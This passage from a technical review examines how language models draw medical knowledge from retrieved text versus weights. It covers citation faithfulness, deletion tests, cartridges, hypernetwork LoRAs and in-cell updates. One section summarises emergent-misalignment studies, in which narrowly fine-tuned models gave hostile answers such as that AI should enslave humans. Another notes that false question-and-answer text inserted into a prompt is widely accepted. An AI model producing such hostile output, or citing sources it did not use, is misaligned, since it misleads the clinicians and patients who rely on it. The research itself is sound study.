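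| Can they trace the answer to a source? | Often, through citations that may be wrong | Only by searching the training data |
| Can they show that the source changed the answer? | Partly, by removing it and running the model again | Partly, by training again without it |
| Can they predict the model's answers to new cases? | Only by testing | Only by testing |

Supplying knowledge as text guarantees only that people can read it. It makes tracing and testing easier, but the model's answers remain hard to predict. A doctor who has read the guideline knows what the next answer should be, but the model may not give it. In ChronoEvo, models recognised many more revisions than they fully applied.

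### Correct and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations, where the passage supports the statement, from faithful ones, where the passage also influenced the statement. For example, a model may have learned in training that clinicians should check a bladder tumour's FGFR status. It can write this from memory, then find and cite a passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. A doctor who follows the citation finds the right advice and sees no sign that the answer came from memory. But if the guideline changes, an answer from memory won't change with it.

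A few copied words can change which passage a model cites. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B answer questions from five retrieved passages and cite one of them after each sentence. They then copied four words of an answer onto the end of a passage the model had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article was still in its context.

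The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and 3% on one based on web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None did clearly better than the original model, and the study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points. The experiment shows that matching words can determine a citation, but it can't show whether the answer itself came from a passage or from memory.

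### Conflicts between the text and the model's memory

Researchers can test where an answer came from by changing the retrieved text to contradict what the model learned. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a fact, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false version throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the false version, it had used the passages; if it repeated the original, which was no longer in its context, it had answered from memory. They set aside cases where the model gave neither.

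| Model | Answers from memory | Of those, answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The models with at least 3 billion weights cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the text. None of the passages they cited when answering from memory contained the date they gave.

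Larger Qwen models relied on memory more, probably because they have memorized more. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest, Qwen2.5 14B, gave a more useful answer that included the date in the passage, the date from memory, and a warning that the source looked wrong. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this.

The rates depended heavily on how implausible the false date was. Qwen2.5 7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the researchers moved the date by 2 to 5 years, and in 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. The earlier *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) found the same pattern with questions about drug doses and other topics. It also found that models often gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in the retrieved text. A real revision usually changes a recommendation by a small, plausible amount, so models may follow it more readily than these tests suggest,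 but they may follow a misprinted dose just as readily.

The usual automatic check on a citation uses a second model to judge whether the passage supports the statement. Abbas and colleagues found that this check could not show whether an answer came from the model's memory or from the text. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. The check scored 0.53 for Qwen2.5 7B when given only the cited passage. It rated the answers from memory as slightly better supported.

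This is partly a failure of the checking model, since the cited passage contained a different date and simply comparing the dates would have caught all 35 cases. In ordinary use, though, the passage and the answering model's memory mostly agree, and then comparing the statement with the passage can't show whether the answer came from the passage or from memory.

### Citations in medical answers

Most studies of medical citations test correctness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked whether a doctor could check each claim from a quotation alone. They gave 14 models the same sections of American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, along with 222 questions that another model had written from those guidelines. Each claim in an answer needed an exact quotation. A program compared the quotations with the guideline,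 and a language model judged whether they supported every part of the claim. Its judgements agreed closely with those of two of the researchers. The table gives the results for eight models, as percentages of their claims:

| Model | Exact quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Whole claim supported somewhere in the text supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
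| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Most of the models could copy a sentence exactly, but many copied too little. Claude Opus 5, for instance, wrote that a woman should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, but its quotation gave only the dose and the purpose, not the week. Most of the claims that lacked full support had added details in this way. Less often, a model stated a recommendation more strongly than the guideline did or applied it to more patients. Only two claims from all 14 models contradicted their quotations.

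The last column shows that the text the models had read usually contained the missing support. Claude models wrote longer sentences, which are harder to support with one quotation, but they also did worse than GPT-5.4 on short sentences. Telling the models to support every point of a claim improved most models' results but did not close the gap. All the questions had answers in the guidelines, so scores could be lower in ordinary use.

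Citations to web pages have similar problems. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit, SourceCheckup (2025), in which at least half of the models' medical responses were not fully supported by the pages they cited.

A statement can be true even when the passage it cites is irrelevant. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), GPT-4o's statements were factual 97.1% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 95.2% when they cited an irrelevant one. GPT-4o had presumably learned most of these facts in training. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has learned less, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%, so an irrelevant citation was a stronger sign that the statement was false.

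In the same evaluation, the retrieved passages also seem to have affected answers in a way that citations don't show, by leading Llama to leave out things it knew. Experts had listed points that a good answer must include. When the search failed to return the evidence for a point, Llama included that point 39.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% when it answered without any retrieved text.

Training can make a model's sources support its claims more often if developers reward this directly. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) compares a medical model rewarded only for its final answers with one also rewarded for citing evidence that supports its claims. Two physicians found that the cited evidence did not support 29.9% of the first model's claims and 5.2% of the second's. The difference is large, but neither figure is a normal error rate because the sample deliberately included extra claims that looked fabricated.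 The physicians also judged only whether the evidence supported each claim, which doesn't show that the model used it.

### The deletion test

A more direct way to find out whether a passage mattered is to take it away. Chlon and Huang, whose law of information gain compares context with weights, use the same unit, bits, to value a single passage:

1. Fix a claim, and record the probability *p* that the model gives it with all the passages in context.
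2. Remove one passage and compute the key-value cache again from the remaining text. Hiding the passage is not enough, because the cache entries for later tokens have already absorbed it.
3. Record the new probability *q* for the same claim.
4. Measure the difference.

For a claim that is either true or false, the passage supplies at least this many bits:

$$d(p \,\|\, q) = p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

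Take the claim that the urology guideline no longer lists sacituzumab govitecan for bladder cancer, with invented probabilities. The model gives it 0.96 with the 2025 passage in context. Without the passage it gives 0.30, because it learned the older advice in training. The passage therefore supplies

$$0.96\log_2\frac{0.96}{0.30} + 0.04\log_2\frac{0.04}{0.70} = 1.611 - 0.165 = 1.446 \text{ bits}$$

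Raising the claim's probability from 0.30 to a target of 0.95 takes 1.389 bits by the same formula, so the passage supplies enough. But if the model gives the claim that sacituzumab govitecan is an antibody–drug conjugate a probability of 0.98 with the passage and 0.97 without it, the passage supplies only 0.003 bits. A citation to the passage could be correct even though the passage barely changed the probability.

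Removing any text can affect a model's output slightly, so Chlon and Huang recommend that the tester also remove, as a control, a passage of the same form that is irrelevant to the claim. Only the difference between the two effects can come from the content of the passage being tested.

They report results for VitaminC, a collection of factual claims that come with evidence that supports them, refutes them or is insufficient. The method flags a claim as unsupported unless the evidence raises its probability from below 0.95 to at least 0.95. The table shows how many claims it flagged with each of two models:

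| Evidence | Claims | Flagged with Qwen2.5 7B | Flagged with GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | 120 | 114 | 112 |
| Refutes the claim | 285 | 261 | 275 |
| Supports the claim | 395 | 103 | 99 |

The score separated supporting from insufficient evidence with an AUROC of 0.91 for both models, but it also flagged about a quarter of the claims that had good evidence. Under the rule, this happens when the model's confidence was already high without the evidence or stayed low with it. A flag in the first case is correct if the purpose is to learn whether the evidence changed the answer, but it is a false alarm if the purpose is to warn a doctor about unsupported advice.

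Removing a passage and checking whether the answer changes measures only what that passage adds to the rest of the context. If the search returns the same recommendation from the full guideline and from the pocket edition, removing either copy alone leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears to matter. Removing both together solves this, but the tester has to know which passages overlap.

The model's memory can hide a passage's role in the same way, and nobody can remove that memory for a test. A model that already knows a fact may still have copied it from the passage. Abbas and colleagues found that removing one passage at a time only weakly distinguished answers drawn from memory from those drawn from the text, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing the probability of the disputed words with and without all the passages did better, with an average AUROC of 0.79. They still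 consider this comparison too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

The test also takes a lot of computation, since with ten passages a full test requires eleven runs of the model for each question. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built deletion into a system that also scores answers and citations, but switched it off for their main evaluation of 7,405 questions. They report one worked example, in which one cited source had little influence and seven uncited ones changed the output. The count of seven is weak evidence because their threshold is designed to label about half of the sources influential. They also compared only the wording of the answers, because their software didn't provide probabilities, and the wording can stay the same even when its probability falls sharply.

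A large effect doesn't mean that the passage was right, since an outdated guideline could change an answer as much as a current one. Each test also covers one question, so a passage that mattered for one patient may not matter for the next.

### Tracing an answer to training examples

For knowledge in the weights, the equivalent of the deletion test is to leave out a training example, train the model again and compare the answers. Nobody can afford to do this for each document in a large model's original training data. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. The influence of a training example *z* on an answer *a* is roughly

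$$\nabla \log P(a)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \log P(z)$$

The first factor is the direction of weight change that would make the answer more probable, and the last is the direction in which training on *z* moves the weights. The score is high when these directions are similar. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the training loss rises in each direction, so including it gives less weight to changes that would raise the loss on the rest of the data.

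Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion weights. A training text's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the question and answer. The same weakness appears in the fine-tuned models that could not name the director of a film described in their training texts.

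In training data, too, the examples that influence an answer are often not the ones a person would call its source. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) traced facts to the training data of a model with 8 billion weights. Their method was better than ordinary keyword search at finding texts that affected the model's predictions, but worse at finding texts that stated the fact.

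*OLMoTrace* (2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches trillions of tokens of training text for stretches that match a model's answer word for word, and returns them within seconds. A match shows that the wording was in the training data, but not that it caused the answer. The tool works only for models whose developers have published their training data, which most commercial developers have not done.

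A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own examples is in a better position because it can search those examples. With a small LoRA file, it can also practically retrain the model without any of the examples about one drug and compare the two versions' answers. Some of the difference will be due to chance, because two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical models. If the original model had already learned about the drug, the advice may stay the same whatever the hospital leaves out.

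### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Finding out what fine-tuning did as a whole is much easier. The hospital asks the original and the fine-tuned model the same questions and compares the answers. With LoRA, the original is easy to restore for this. The comparison reveals changes only in what the questions cover. Researchers found that one model answered "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate because they tested it on something other than food.

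Researchers can also compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran both versions of a model on random text unrelated to the training and averaged the difference in activations. When they added this average to the model's activations, the model produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. This could help an outsider discover the general subject and format of the data a developer used, but not which training example lies behind an answer. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces.

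### Unintended effects of narrow training

Reading every training example may not be enough to predict what a fine-tuned model will do. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained insecure code without disclosing the flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, including that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

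A second version of the data had the same flawed code, but the person in each example said they needed it to teach a security class. Training on this version did not produce hostile answers. The wider effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the model's intentions. A reviewer who checked only the code could not have distinguished the two sets.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* by training on harmful medical advice, even with a LoRA update of rank 1, the lowest possible. No hospital would choose such data, and these experiments used far more bad examples than a careful review would let through. But data that passes a safety check can still change a model's behaviour in unrelated areas.

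Text can also mislead a model in ways its author did not foresee, as happened with the experience notes. Once someone notices the problem, though, removing text is easier than undoing a change in the weights.

### Medical rules as code

A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by having a language model write explicit rules, which an ordinary program then applies. Two systems from 2026 do this and keep every version of the rules.

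In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the rules are a short Python function that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as depression, from a table of measurements. A language model writes the first version using statistics about the training cases and general medical knowledge. It then makes small changes to thresholds, weights or conditions based on the cases the function got wrong. The system saves each working version with the reason for the change, then picks the one that does best on separate validation cases. The chosen function runs without the language model, so anyone can follow it line by line and work out what it will predict for a new patient.

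The price is accuracy when data are plentiful. The test sets had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so guessing would score 50%:

| Data | Training cases | Rules | Best standard method listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical care | 10 | 64.1% | 58.2% (explainable boosting machine) |
| Critical care | 1,000 | 70.8% | 76.9% (XGBoost) |
| UK Biobank, depression | 3,000 | 56.1% | 67.5% (LightGBM) |

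Medical knowledge made up for the lack of data when there were only ten cases. With 3,000 cases, the depression rules did little better than guessing, while a method that combines many decision trees kept improving.

Xu and colleagues also simulated a change in medical practice. They removed an older set of sepsis criteria from the data, added a newer one, and supplied 40 new cases. Revising the old rules gave 58.9% accuracy, and writing new ones from scratch gave 59.1%. The revised rules caught more positive cases but raised more false alarms. The main benefit of revising was that a reviewer could see which lines had changed. A readable rule can still be medically wrong, and the automatic checks covered the code but not the medical reasons given for it. The system has not been tried on free text or images.

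In *Uncertainty Reasoning with Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract symptoms, test results and risk factors from a doctor's or patient's own words. Rules written in Prolog, a logic programming language, then rank the possible diagnoses. One rule suggests stable angina for a patient who has chest pain on exertion and a risk factor but no raised troponin (a sign of heart damage). Every edit creates a dated snapshot of the rules. A comparison tool lists added or deleted rules and changed weights, so a doctor can find out why the system's diagnosis differs from last month's.

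On hospital records, the system ranked a correct diagnosis first in 57.2% of cases, against 53.3% for GPT-4o. On questions that patients had sent to an online service, it did so in 42.0% of cases, against 48.6% for GPT-4o. Some of those patients had diseases that the rules didn't cover, and transparency doesn't help in such cases. GPT-4o still led, by a smaller margin, after the researchers removed these cases and other unsuitable ones. The rules also don't account for how symptoms develop over time.

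Part of this system remains opaque. The language model determines what counts as a symptom and how severe it is, and similar past cases affect the weights. A doctor can check the logic from the extracted facts to the diagnosis, but has to compare those facts with the original note to check them.

### What US guidance asks for

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check advice helps determine whether software counts as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. One is that a health professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so does not have to rely primarily on it. The other three exclude, among other things, software that analyses medical images or advises patients directly.

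The Food and Drug Administration explains how it reads these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance that it revised in January 2026 and that is not legally binding. It recommends that the software or its labelling give the following in plain language:

- its purpose, and the users and patients it is for
- the medical information it needs as input
- how it arrives at recommendations, and what data its developers relied on
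- the results of tests of its performance
- anything missing or unusual in the individual patient's data that the professional should take into account.

Software for urgent decisions generally does not meet the condition, because a doctor in an emergency has no time for such a review.

A system that supplies knowledge as text can show, next to each answer, the recommendation, its edition and the patients it applies to, so the doctor can check whether it fits the patient. The results of Zhang and colleagues matter here because quotations that leave out part of the claim make this check harder. The answer also depends on the model that turned the passage into advice for this patient, so the maker still has to explain how that model works and how well it did in tests.

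A fine-tuned model used alone has no retrieved passage to show. The maker can describe the training examples and test results, but from these the doctor can learn how reliable the software is in general and little about why it gave this advice. A search that finds the relevant guideline line after the model has answered could help. Such a citation would be unfaithful by design, but it would let the doctor judge the advice against an independent source, which is the purpose of the condition. The guidance does not require proof that a cited passage caused the recommendation.

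Software that uses explicit rules meets the condition most easily, because the doctor can read the rule that applied. Software that fails the condition can still be sold, but its maker has to meet the requirements for medical devices.

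## Can written knowledge be converted into weights, or the two routes combined?

A document in the context uses tokens with every question, and a document trained into a model is hard to remove. Several newer methods try to avoid both problems by turning each document into a separate file of numbers, which the model loads instead of reading the text. Another approach keeps the text and trains the model to make better use of it.

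### Context distillation

Most of these conversions use context distillation, in which the same model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher has the document in its context, and the student instead has a small set of extra trainable parameters.

1. A language model writes questions about the document.
2. The teacher answers them with the document in its context.
3. The student gets the same questions without the document. At each token of the answer, a program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's.
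4. Training adjusts the extra numbers to bring the two sets of probabilities closer together.

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, write the objective like this:

$$\min_{Z}\sum_{(x,c)}\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid c,\,x_{<i})\,\|\,P_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\big)$$

*Z* is the set of extra numbers, *c* is a piece of the document, *x* is a conversation about that piece, and $x_{<i}$ is the part of the conversation before token *i*. *P* gives the teacher's probabilities for the next token and $P_Z$ the student's. KL is again the average number of extra bits needed to encode a token using the wrong probabilities. The model's own weights stay frozen.

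Suppose the question is whether the urologists still list sacituzumab govitecan for bladder cancer. The teacher, given the 2025 edition, assigns "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" 0.1. The student still reflects the older advice and assigns "no" 0.3 and "yes" 0.7. That token adds 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.7) = 1.15 bits to the total. It adds nothing once the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

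Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers uses only the tokens the teacher wrote, while distillation also uses the probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained on the same conversations both ways and compared the results on a translation test, scored by counting shared sequences of characters. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 24.9 and distillation scored 33.5. After next-token training on the raw document, the model could reproduce it almost perfectly but did poorly on other kinds of question, a result similar to that of continued pretraining in the news experiments.

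The student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher drops the condition "only after platinum-based chemotherapy", the objective rewards the student for dropping it too.

### Cartridges

A cartridge is a short key-value cache made by context distillation. It has far fewer entries than an ordinary cache, which has one for every token of the document. The entries start as the cache of the document's opening tokens, and training adjusts them until the model answers as if it had the whole document in its context.

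Eyuboglu and colleagues matched the quality of using the full text with 38.6 times less memory, averaged over their tests, and a server handling many users could generate 26.4 times as many tokens per second. They reduced memory use by a factor of up to 10 for patient records and up to 100 for research papers. A tenfold reduction would shrink the urology guideline's cache from 13 gigabytes to 1.3. A cartridge can also cover a document too long for the model to process at once. The researchers made one from a 484,000-token textbook for a model with a limit of 128,000 tokens.

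Preparation took about 30 minutes per document on eight Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, that costs $12 per document, much less than paying clinicians to test the result.

Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, gave every document its own cartridge and tested collections of up to 496 documents with Qwen3-8B. The figures are percentages of correct answers when the program loads the right document:

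| Documents | Full text | Cartridge, 2 times smaller | 20 times smaller | 100 times smaller | No document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records | 87.4 | 81.1 | 78.9 | 77.3 | 37.5 |
| Stories and articles | 82.5 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.4 | 43.6 |
| IT support notes | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 74.7 | 21.1 |
| Financial reports | 66.8 | 62.7 | 45.0 | 23.0 | 2.9 |

Support notes lost nothing even at the smallest size, while financial reports, which are full of tables, lost most of their value. A guideline has both prose and tables of doses, stages and grades, so its average score could hide a serious loss in the tables.

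Hardalov and colleagues report that preparation takes 100 to 200 generated questions per document, with one answer to each. Ten to twenty passes through the data usually reached 95% of the best result, although the main experiments ran for 80. Training on the 20 patient records took about 12,480 steps. Asking for 20 questions in one request, instead of one at a time, cut the cost of generating them to as little as a twentieth.

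Hardalov and colleagues used search to choose which cartridges to load. They searched the original text, then loaded the cartridges of the documents that contained the matching passages. On the patient records, this method and ordinary RAG both scored 75.4%, but the cartridges took up 2,673 tokens per question, compared with 9,860 for the passages. Cartridges 100 times smaller than the text scored 76.5% and took up 566 tokens. Ordinary RAG scored higher on the financial reports, and on the support notes it scored 73.2% against 71.0% for the cartridges, probably because those answers depend on exact wording.

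To load the cache, the hospital has to run its own model. A hospital that uses a commercial provider's model can already get a large discount on repeated text through prompt caching, without any training.

### Unrelated questions

The objective contains only conversations about the document, so it doesn't train the student to answer questions on other subjects. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Cartridges++* that a loaded cartridge makes such answers worse. The model scored lower on general knowledge and followed instructions less reliably. It sometimes justified an unrelated answer with an invented quotation from the stored document. An irrelevant document in the context also distracts a model, but the cartridge did more damage than the full text it replaced. Models with cartridges also often answered as though the document contained evidence it lacked, which is dangerous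 in medicine.

The researchers tested two remedies. In the first, a small part of the training data comes from general conversations, for which the teacher is the model without the document. Making these conversations 1% of the data helped, and 5% restored much of the lost ability with little harm to answers about the document. Very large shares made those answers worse.

The second remedy is to keep the cartridge unchanged but load it only for relevant questions. A program compares each question with the ten most similar training questions and loads the cartridge only if the average similarity is high enough. This router accepted over 90% of relevant questions and rejected over 90% of unrelated ones. In a hospital, the more serious error is wrongly rejecting a question about the guideline, because the model then answers from memory, possibly with the old advice, and the doctor may see no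 sign of it.

Other stored forms can have the same problem. When Eyuboglu and colleagues stored a document as a LoRA, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as they made the LoRA larger. With cartridges of similar sizes, accuracy fell only to 54.3%.

### A network that writes the LoRA

Distillation has to start again for every document. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another model, to do the conversion in one pass. It was trained on many documents, each with questions and the teacher's answers, to produce a LoRA that brings the student close to the teacher. The trained hypernetwork has 309 million weights and converts a new document into a LoRA in under a second, without questions or further training.

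On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the model with the generated LoRA reached 82.5% of the score it had with the passage in its context. The model scored about the same when it instead read a version of the passage that another program had shortened to 40% of its length. That loss would be hard to accept for a treatment guideline, but a quick, approximate memory may be good enough for a user's preferences.

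For long documents, the network converts each piece separately and places the resulting matrices side by side, which has the same effect as adding the updates:

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + \dots + B_KA_K$$

In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in irrelevant text. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, although they had trained the network on texts of at most 256 tokens and the base model, Gemma 2 2B, has a context window of only 8,000. Retaining one number is much easier than retaining a hundred recommendations that differ in small ways, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would handle guidelines.

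Larger hypernetworks may do better. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, trained versions with 167 million to 2.8 billion weights on questions built from Wikidata, a large database of facts. Each doubling in size reduced the error by about the same proportion (a power law). Making the network deeper helped about as much as making it wider, but enlarging the model that receives the LoRA helped more than either. As that model grew, ordinary LoRA training and full fine-tuning improved slightly faster than the hypernetwork on subjects included in training, but the hypernetwork improved faster on three subjects left out of training (philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering).

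Dhankhar and colleagues studied one fixed collection of facts, whereas Doc-to-LoRA converts one document at a time. Their test questions also shared no facts with the training questions. The results therefore suggest that hypernetworks generalise well as they grow, but don't show how completely a larger one would store a particular guideline.

### Facts in the rounding gaps

In-cell learning changes a model's weights without changing the file the developer released. Developers often release models in 4-bit form, where each weight is one of 16 values multiplied by a scale shared by a block of weights. Suppose one weight was released as 0.30, and the nearest values available to it were 0.20 and 0.40. Anything between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.30, so the model can run with 0.33 instead, and rounding the weights will still reproduce the released file.

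Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, train only inside these gaps:

$$w' = w + M\tanh\big(s\,(BA)\big)$$

Here *w* is the released value of a weight, *M* is the distance to the nearest edge of its gap (0.05 in the example), and *BA* is the entry for that weight in a LoRA-like product. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, training cannot move the weight out of its gap. *s* sets how quickly the weight approaches the edge.

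Published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma learned 83% to 99% of a set of real facts. With no retrieved text in the prompt, they correctly answered 78% to 88% of the questions about obscure subjects that the released model had got wrong. Less prior knowledge of a subject predicted a larger gain. When the researchers taught eight Python libraries one at a time, accuracy rose by about 10.7 points where the model had little prior knowledge, but by only 2.7 points for the library where it had the most. Training loss fell normally for that library too, so a falling loss doesn't show that the model has learned the material.

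The gaps fill up as updates accumulate. After five later updates, a model retained 19.3% of what it had first learned, or 84.8% if each update also repeated a sample of the older material. Rounding the updated weights to a new 4-bit file makes room again but means giving up the original file. The researchers taught six sets of facts to an 8-billion-weight model, rounding the weights this way after every second set and repeating older material throughout. The model kept nearly all the old facts, but the share of new facts it could learn still fell from 76% for the first set to 38% for the sixth.

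The method is meant for organisations that have tested or certified an exact file, which they can restore at any time by subtracting the update. But the updated model gives different answers, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that earlier tests still apply to it. A regulator that considers how a change affects safety would have the same reason to ask for new tests as after ordinary fine-tuning.

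### Replacing, combining and inspecting stored documents

| | Cartridge for each document | LoRA for each document | In-cell update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace or remove one document | Delete the file and build another | Delete the file and write another | Subtract the whole update, including any other documents trained with it |
| Combine several | Works best if they were trained together | Add them, or let a search pick one | Train one after another, repeating old material |
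| Read what is stored | No | No | No |

Separate files make removal easy, but they don't always work together. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of cartridges for companies' annual reports, and the model could answer questions that needed both. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, joined separately trained cartridges for patient records. Accuracy fell by 4 points with two cartridges, which could be chance, by 17 with four, and by 26 with eight. Every cartridge begins with a start-of-text marker, but the model's input should have only one. Deleting the extra markers recovered 14 of the 26 points lost with eight cartridges.

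With all 20 patient records loaded, Hardalov and colleagues measured 26.0% accuracy for cartridges trained separately, close to the 20% expected from guessing. They then trained the cartridges together, sometimes loading other patients' cartridges while the model learned to answer about one. This raised accuracy to 77.8%, almost as high as with only the right cartridge loaded. Each patient's information still seemed to stay in its own file, because accuracy was about 30% on questions about patients whose cartridges were absent. A hospital could therefore delete one record. Adding one may be harder, since the new cartridge would not have been trained with the old ones. Shepard tried a different form of joint training, mixing material from other records into 30% of the training conversations, but it gave no protection.

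The alternative is to keep adding to a single cartridge. Shepard added 13 patient records to one cartridge, one at a time. Training on only the new record at each step took about one-fifteenth of the compute of starting afresh, but the final cartridge scored 37.5%, hardly better than the 35.0% scored by a cartridge that was never updated. Repeating half of the older training data raised the score to 51.8% and took about half the compute of starting afresh. LoRA files have the same weakness when developers put everything into one. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026) reports severe forgetting in that case and proposes a separate LoRA for each document, with a search to find the right one and a check on whether to use any.

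Adding a correction to the prompt is not a safe substitute for a rebuild. Shepard gave Llama 3.1 8B a 6,000-token text containing one outdated fact, either as text or as an ordinary saved cache, and added one sentence with the correct fact. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used the correction in only about a third of cases. The wording of the correction mattered far more than the method of delivery. When the correction repeated the question and then gave the answer, the model used it in 92% of cases, but it also accepted a false answer in the same form in 88%. A hospital could write its stopgap corrections as questions and answers, but anyone else who can add text to the prompt could use the same form to insert false answers.

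Nobody can read a cartridge or a LoRA to check what it contains. If the hospital keeps the source text, it can rebuild the file, but the text doesn't show what the file has retained. Hardalov and colleagues examined the training data for nine financial reports and found that only 41% of the distinct numbers in it came from the reports. Most of the others were calculations or rounded figures, and 9% of all the numbers were made up. For Lockheed Martin, a sentence about a fall in operating profit appeared in 87% of the relevant training examples, while the yearly sales figures in the table appeared in 3% to 5%. The model got all four test questions about those sales figures wrong.

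Checking the training questions would have revealed that gap, but not every error. In a report on UPS, two share indexes appeared equally often in the training data, and the model still gave the value of one when it needed the other. If two drugs' doses were confused in the same way, the mistake would be easy to see on a guideline page but invisible in the stored file. A hospital would have to test every recommendation separately and keep the source text on screen for the doctor.

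### Training a model to use retrieved text

The opposite approach trains the skill of reading passages into the weights and keeps changeable facts outside them. One reason to try it is that irrelevant passages can do harm. *MUDDLE* (2026) reports that this harm depends on how the passages relate to the question.

Retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, or RAFT, is the older method. As *LLM-Assisted Question-Answering on Technical Documents Using Structured Data-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes it, each training example has a question, a passage that contains the answer, some distracting passages that don't, and an answer with its reasoning written out. That project made one example from each of 1,040 pieces of text, and each example had two distracting passages. Of these pieces, 300 came from general documents, to keep the model from becoming too specialised.

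An example for the urology guideline might ask what to consider after platinum-based chemotherapy. It would include the right table row, a passage about sacituzumab govitecan in breast cancer, and one about early bladder cancer. Its answer would explain which passage applies to the patient. When the guideline changes, the hospital replaces the passages in its document store and keeps the trained model.

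The examples contain this year's recommendations, so the model might also memorise them. Contextual shadowing should limit this, because the passage with the answer comes first in each example. This effect was a drawback when the aim was to put news into the weights, but it is useful here because the aim is to keep the facts out of them.

*Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) applies RAFT to questions for nuclear reactor operators. It trains the model on the passages that its own search returns, including bad ones, so that training resembles actual use. But the passages for the example answers came from a different search. Some of those answers may rely on facts missing from the passages the model sees, and training on them could teach it to guess.

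Learning to ignore bad passages probably helps the strongest models less than it used to, because they already cope well with irrelevant text, but smaller models have more to learn. Recent work extends the idea from retrieved text to documents stored in weights. *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) stores each document as a LoRA by context distillation and trains two more LoRAs that stay the same for every document. One helps the teacher write answers that are useful for storage, and the other helps the student answer from what is stored. Both are trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when the student answers correctly.

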